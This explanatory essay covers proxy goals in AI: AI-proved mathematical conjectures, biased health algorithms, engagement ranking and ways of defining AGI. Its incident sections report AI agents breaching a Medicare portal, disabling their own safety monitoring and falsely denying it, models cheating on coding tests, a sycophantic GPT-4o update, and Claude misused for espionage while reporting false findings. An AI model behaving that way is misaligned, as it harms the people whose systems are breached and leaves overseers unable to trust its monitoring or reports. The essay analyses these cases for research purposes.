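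Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can focus intensely only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. Yang Liang (2026) explains in the Chinese news site DoNews that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

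The same announcement included a Lean proof, by OpenAI's system, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, which says that the time needed to decide whether a long logical formula can be satisfied must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed it to argue that other problems were hard, and researchers now have to reconsider those arguments. Nobody has yet used the result to make practical software faster.

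The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For instance, there are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of this number is wrong by at most about 18 billion. Many theorems that depended on assuming the hypothesis no longer need that assumption.

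Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Such a proof could still mislead people if its formal statement differed from the actual hypothesis, or if Lean's proof-checking kernel had a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a statement that number theorists had already vetted. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

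AI models became very good at finding flaws in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent asked to prove a hard theorem might exploit a flaw instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this without being told to, but wrote one of the two verified checkers partly in response to this concern. Few fields let people repair a proxy this thoroughly, and even in mathematics the repair takes work. Four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

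### Solving problems and understanding them

Whether these results are a success also depends on what mathematicians want. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that a solution is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

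The proxy used to work well because people could hardly solve a famous problem without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. An AI can produce a solution without the new ideas or the simplification. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the AI's paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was bizarre. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the Riemann proof were more than 250,000 pages long. Reading them at 40 pages a day would take 17 years.

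This looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, although it isn't obvious that anyone has lost anything. People can still study a proof that nobody understands, and knowing that a result is true may make it easier to understand why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes outside experts organising groups to make sense of them.

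In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving an attribute out of a proxy does harm when the system takes resources away from that attribute. The medallists think something like this is happening in mathematics. Mathematicians choose problems for students partly to develop their skills, and careers depend on credit for results. The declaration warns that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work.

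There is some evidence that rumours of rival results are making researchers hurry. OpenAI began an effort on the remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. It used about 10,000 agents, at a cost in the millions of dollars, and soon announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related research, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from that work. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed out a result of their own because of rumours that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

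Other mathematicians reject the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Humans produced the classification of finite simple groups, yet it takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Aaronson thinks asking people not to solve open problems with AI is untenable, because it would protect mathematicians' careers without any argument that it helps the public. His objection seems right against a ban, but the medallists asked for something weaker. Neither reply gives a reason to think understanding will keep up with the proofs.

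### Gains in the wider economy

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow if people understood the ideas. The economic figures are also modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom that came with it. These figures mostly reflect spending on AI and shareholders' wealth, and would look much the same for a while even if the models were useless. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

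The gains may still grow, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. National statistics may also miss benefits such as a free and accurate answer to a medical question. But so far, AI's success in mathematics has not been followed by a large rise in measured productivity.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The clearest record of harm from a misspecified goal involves a much weaker system. In the 2010s, many US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which was easier to measure from insurance records.

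*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with medical records at one large hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score needed for automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had applied the same standard of sickness to everyone, the Black share of the enrolled group would have risen from 18% to 47%.

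The algorithm already predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the disparity. The harm also required little optimisation, since choosing the top 3% is only about 5 bits of selection. It could spread because software of this kind covered an estimated 200 million people a year. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

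The case is unusually well documented because this hospital kept both the algorithm's scores and the records needed to check them. Elsewhere, neither a sick patient whom the algorithm passed over nor the patient's doctor would have had any way of knowing it.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies also can't easily measure whether people value a post, so they rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking selects posts that people value, using data from Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of about 800 users, they collected the posts that the algorithm had ranked highest and the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets, so the results don't depend on what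 kind of people prefer which feed.

Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. Hostility towards political opponents appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the recent posts. The algorithm's choices also made users feel worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its choices of political posts. Engagement therefore seems to be a reasonable proxy for much of what people want to read, but a poor one for subjects where they respond to posts that annoy them.

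Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by another proxy, whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people asked for less from the other side.

It is harder to show that engagement ranking changes people's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation. The experiment changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so it can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Still, the evidence that engagement ranking irritates people is much stronger than the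 evidence that it polarises a country.

### A flattering chatbot

General systems that learn from people's reactions can go wrong in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

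In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so although OpenAI wanted answers that were good for its users, it had put more weight on answers that pleased them at the time.

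So a misspecified goal probably explains the episode, though the evidence is OpenAI's own judgement. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination, but it didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

The checks before release had much the same flaw as the reward. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. At the time, most organisations would also have trusted a large set of favourable numbers over a few people's vague unease.

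### Agents that go too far

An agent with access to other people's systems can do more direct damage. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

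On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A misspecified goal could explain over-persistence. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and seldom penalises how it finishes them, the agent learns to work around obstacles. Users want this when the obstacle is a broken link, but not when it is an access control. In controlled tests, models that cheated on impossible coding tasks behaved similarly. But an agent could also act this way because it misread an instruction or didn't recognise a boundary. A published description of a single incident isn't enough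 to tell these causes apart, because that requires running the case again with one thing changed.

Nineteen cases also don't give a rate. If the agents had carried out 10 million tasks, nineteen cases would be about one in 500,000, but the list contains only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so the true rate could be much higher. The cluster in May and June might mean that a particular model behaved worse, or equally that more people were using agents or that someone searched those months' records more carefully.

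Lists of incidents are also more likely to include harms that leave traces and have an identifiable victim, such as break-ins. Slightly bad advice given to a million people may do neither, so it is easier to miss. The harm from the cost-based health algorithm was also easy to miss, because the system looked like a success to anyone who checked only its predictions. Benefits can go unrecorded too, since nobody files a report when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor in time. Subtracting the recorded harms from the recorded benefits therefore doesn't give a meaningful balance.

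### Misuse and ordinary mistakes

Sometimes the user supplies the bad goal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and succeeded against a small number. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers concealed their purpose by claiming to be doing legitimate security testing.

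An AI that followed its user's wishes more faithfully would have been even more useful to the attackers, so a failure to capture what the user wanted doesn't explain this harm. To prevent misuse, developers need a system that sometimes refuses its user, so the true goal has to include the interests of people outside the conversation. From the developer's side, one could call Claude's help a failure to specify that wider goal. But the attackers also lied about the facts, and such lies can deceive even a system with perfect values.

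Claude also made mistakes during the campaign. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

Even such errors can result from a flawed measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who pursue high scores encourage guessing. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Scoring can't account for every false statement, since some questions are hard, but it means that "error" and "misspecified goal" can both explain the same false statement.

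### Software flaws

Finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair a program and those who attack it. An automatic check can often confirm a suspected flaw, as it can a formal proof, by testing whether the flaw lets someone do something forbidden. AI has become very good at finding such flaws.

Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws doubled with the total, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Attackers may have found and used some of these flaws anyway, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase.

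Some companies can repair flaws almost as fast as AI finds them. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Other software depends on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who have to understand each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although the list may lag behind the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026) made the same criticism in its headline, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The number of flaws found is only a proxy for safer software, because it can rise for a long time before people are any safer.

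The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well AI can attack computer networks in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had not planted any way into the network. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over, and as recently as April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

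The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, low enough for a company to test its own network this way every week. A criminal who obtained an equally capable model without safeguards could afford to attack a new company just as often.

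Defenders have some advantages. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. But a company that repairs 99% of 1,000 serious flaws still has 10 left, and an attacker may need only one.

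## Definitions and measures of general intelligence

The language models that took over the UK institute's test network are clearly broader than AlphaFold. But researchers who try to define general intelligence disagree about how to measure breadth and whether it is the right thing to measure.

The choice of definition can matter commercially. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement that gave Microsoft first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI reached AGI. If OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI, a panel of experts would have to verify the claim, and to do so they would have to decide which work to count and which people to compare the system with.

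### Performance in every possible environment

The broadest definition of intelligence covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses this idea as a formula. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

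The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words, one adds up the agent's results everywhere, and halves the weight of an environment for each extra bit it takes to describe. The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

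Suppose there were only three environments: two simple games that take 2 and 3 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 10 (real chess would take far more). A specialist that plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.5 in each simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. Legg and Hutter similarly expected Deep Blue to score below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

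Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general way to calculate *K*. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". Estimates can approach the true value, but nobody can be sure how close they are. A practical test would have to randomly generate a sample of environments and measure how well the agent does in them.

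The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In the example above, a language that had a one-bit command for chess and made every other program one bit longer would give the specialist a score of 0.5 and the learner only 0.09. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only very simple languages but accept that nobody has found an elegant solution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes defining intelligence by good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Under this weighting, running a hospital ward well would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because describing a ward takes a very long program. The score would depend mostly on success in tiny abstract games, which few people want an AI to play.

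By this definition, Deep Blue is very far from a general system, and getting better at chess would hardly bring it closer. But humans may not score close to the maximum either. Much of the brain is set up to process input from the human senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future, would get the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, because it would have to compute *K*.

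### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues against judging intelligence by skill, however many tasks a test contains. He argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and copies the right response could master any video game.

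OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form,

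efficiency on a task = difficulty of generalising to it ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average efficiency over some range of tasks. Suppose two learners with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition, even if the second keeps practising and eventually wins every match.

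People keep changing the test for machine intelligence after AI passes it. Chess, for example, was a popular test until Deep Blue won. Scientific American presents such changes as a way of preserving human distinctiveness. Chollet's explanation is more charitable. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but Deep Blue got its skill from its engineers. This is a good reason to stop using chess as a test, but it doesn't justify inventing a new requirement every time a machine meets the old one. Agreeing on the test beforehand would avoid that.

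Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, because its designers couldn't have foreseen every kitchen. Humans show extreme generalisation, since they can handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that neural networks generalised locally. The mathematical results of 2026 go beyond local generalisation, because no model could have found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by copying a similar one from its training data.

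It is harder to say how efficiently today's models learn, because that depends on what counts as experience. A language model can pick up an invented grammatical rule from three examples in a conversation, which is very efficient if only those examples count, but not if the trillions of words it was trained on count too. People also start with some knowledge from evolution, though Chollet thinks it is limited to basics such as knowing that objects persist and how to count small numbers.

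For a fair comparison, Chollet wants tests to rely only on those basics, and thinks systems with more built-in knowledge shouldn't take them. Large language models know vastly more, which makes their scores harder to interpret on ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests that grew out of the 2019 paper. In August, Green Flag Digital's *Top AI Models and LLM Leaderboards* (2026) listed best results of 92.5% on the second version and about 30% on the third. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the definition relies so heavily on one type of puzzle that it may measure aptitude for such puzzles.

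### Separating breadth from level

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, takes a more practical approach. It rates a system on performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

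"Emerging" performance roughly matches that of an unskilled person. The next level up, "competent", matches the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert" and "virtuoso" performance match the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" performance beats everyone. A general system has to reach its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

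Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, are at the virtuoso level but narrow. More skill at Go could raise AlphaGo to the superhuman level, but it would still be narrow. A chatbot can therefore be much closer to AGI than AlphaGo, even if it does nothing as well as AlphaGo plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from around 2024 reached only the "emerging" level of AGI on this scheme.

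The scheme's two categories of generality are too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees, which makes it easier to describe a system that handles all office work but nothing else. The levels also require a given standard on "most" tasks. Suppose a model is at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th percentile on the other 40. If "most" means more than half, the model is a virtuoso AGI, but if "most" means 90%, it doesn't reach the competent level. This choice matters because today's models perform unevenly across tasks.

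### Ten abilities in one score

Psychologists have long had to measure intelligence in people, who, like AI systems, are better at some things than others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, based on more than a century of test results. The AGI score covers ten of these abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

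| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has a maximum, so a system can't make up for a weakness by being superhuman elsewhere. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the theorems AI proved in 2026 would not raise a newer model's score. The limit is deliberate, because the comparison is with one educated person rather than the combined skills of all experts. The score also leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs AI can do.

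Equal weights are simple but hard to justify. For example, reacting quickly counts as much as reasoning, so a system that couldn't reason about anything new could still score 90.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now out of date, but in August 2026 they were still the only models listed on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored about 162. Nobody can convert that gain into points on the ten-ability score, because a model could achieve it by improving at mathematics and coding while its long-term memory stayed at zero.

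### How much one weakness should count

The total is an arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so strengths can offset weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that this overstates how general a system is, since reasoning depends on memory and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalises weaknesses more heavily. A harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, penalises them even more.

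Take a system that scores 90% in nine abilities and vary the tenth.

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 1% | 81 | 57 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 81 | 36 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 81 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean never falls below 81, while the other two fall to zero. All three belong to one family,

*M* = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

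where *s* stands for the individual scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati avoids choosing one value by averaging the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-4 then scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24.

These stricter scores have a problem too. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. If GPT-5's zero for long-term memory is counted as 1%, the geometric mean of its ten scores in the table is 39. Counting it as a ten-thousandth of 1% gives 15, although no memory test is precise enough to tell those two percentages apart.

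Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would jump to 54. Whether that jump is reasonable depends on what the missing ability prevents. Someone with severe amnesia, who can't form new memories, may still hold a conversation and solve equations, so it would be absurd to give them zero for general intelligence, as a geometric mean would. Yet they couldn't learn a new job, and an arithmetic mean would barely reflect that.

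Fourati supports the stricter score by pointing out that GPT-5's result on it, 24, is closer to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results than its arithmetic mean is, which the paper gives as 58. This is weak support, because there is no reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

### Profiles instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's newer framework, which avoids the problem of combining scores by reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

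The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers haven't seen.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

A system that falls below the median in even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real tasks that most people can do, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings.

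Most people would fail a standard that required them to be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so more would pass, but still fewer than half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as well-rounded as a typical adult.

Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't exist yet. They see large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many existing tests are also public, so the answers may have been in the models' training data.

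Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including the harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it can remember, see and do. A model that forgets everything between conversations could then do well on memory if its harness let it save notes and read them later. Hendrycks and colleagues are more wary of such workarounds and want to know whether the system has the underlying ability. The whole system matters more to someone choosing an assistant. But results for whole systems are harder to compare, and Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward implication that a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

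### Whether people are general

Apart from universal intelligence, all of these measures take people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. For instance, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess. It isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

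Chollet gives a similar example. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. As Goldfeder and colleagues summarise this view, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable.

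Hassabis is right in principle, since a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program step by step. But at one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, while an ordinary computer can do them in about a second. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection, that people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Being a universal computer also doesn't make something generally intelligent. The machine that ran Deep Blue could have run any other program that fitted in its memory, but Deep Blue was still narrow.

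The "tiny sliver" argument also proves too much. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes a table with about 10³⁰ entries to write out, and almost no such rule has a much shorter description. No brain could learn a typical one, and no computer could store it. If a general system had to cope with problems like these, which almost nobody needs to solve, nothing could ever be general.

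Hassabis is right that people can learn calculus and fly aircraft, though evolution prepared them for neither. LeCun and the others are right that this flexibility has limits, and that AI could do more than match people. Both can be true because generality is always relative to a set of tasks and a budget. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that unless these are specified, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. Even "human-level" is incomplete, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use.

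In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring a system's expected performance across a specified mix of tasks, rather than a hidden quality called intelligence. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 10% of household tasks. If nine in ten of the tasks are office work, its expected success rate is 82%, but if the two kinds are equally common, it is 50%. Two people who disagree about whether the model is general may therefore only have different mixes of tasks in mind.

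Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a new goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo people at any important task they do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. Their goal doesn't treat human ability as the limit, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

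### Whether today's large models are narrow

| Definition | Are today's large models narrow? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: performance in all computable environments | Much less so than Deep Blue, but nobody can calculate how they compare with people |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Not in what they can do, but they learn inefficiently if their training counts as experience |
| Morris and colleagues: breadth and level | No, though their level depends on what "most tasks" means |
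| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Narrower than an educated adult at the last official score, in 2025 |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | Unknown until someone measures a profile |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: speed of adaptation | Specialised, but so are people |

None of these definitions puts a large language model in the same category as Deep Blue. The leading models could still be narrower than people, most plausibly because they may not retain what they learn while working and because they need so much data to become skilled. A developer can partly make up for the first weakness with a harness that saves notes. The second matters most for tasks with little data to learn from, such as a trade that people teach by demonstration and seldom write down.

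## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Comparing a specialised system with a general one on the same task gives some idea of how much a system gains by doing only one thing, which none of the definitions shows. The comparison is rarely fair, because the two systems usually come from different years and used very different amounts of computing power.

### Chess, shogi and Go

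IBM designed every part of Deep Blue for chess. Experts chose which features of a position mattered, such as the safety of the king. The program combined these features into a score and searched a huge number of continuations for the best one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that adapting such a program to another problem takes a lot of work.

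Their own program, AlphaZero, starts with only the rules of a game and learns the rest by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore the most promising continuations, and arrives at better probabilities for the moves.
3. The program chooses a move using the search's probabilities, and repeats this until the game ends.
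4. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its prediction closer to the actual result.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss function is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the result, *v* the network's prediction, *π* the search's probability for each move and *p* the network's. Suppose the network predicted 0.2 in a game it went on to win. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64. If the search preferred the first of two moves by 70% to 30% and the network had these the wrong way round, the second term is 0.95, and it falls to 0.61 if the network learns to match the search. The network gradually learns to guess immediately what the search took time to work out, which makes the next search better.

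Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings to train AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, though on more than 5,000 specialised chips. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also won 90 of 100 games against the champion shogi program Elmo, and 60 of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program.

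The method is fairly general, but the trained systems are narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues think that as computing power grows, developers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

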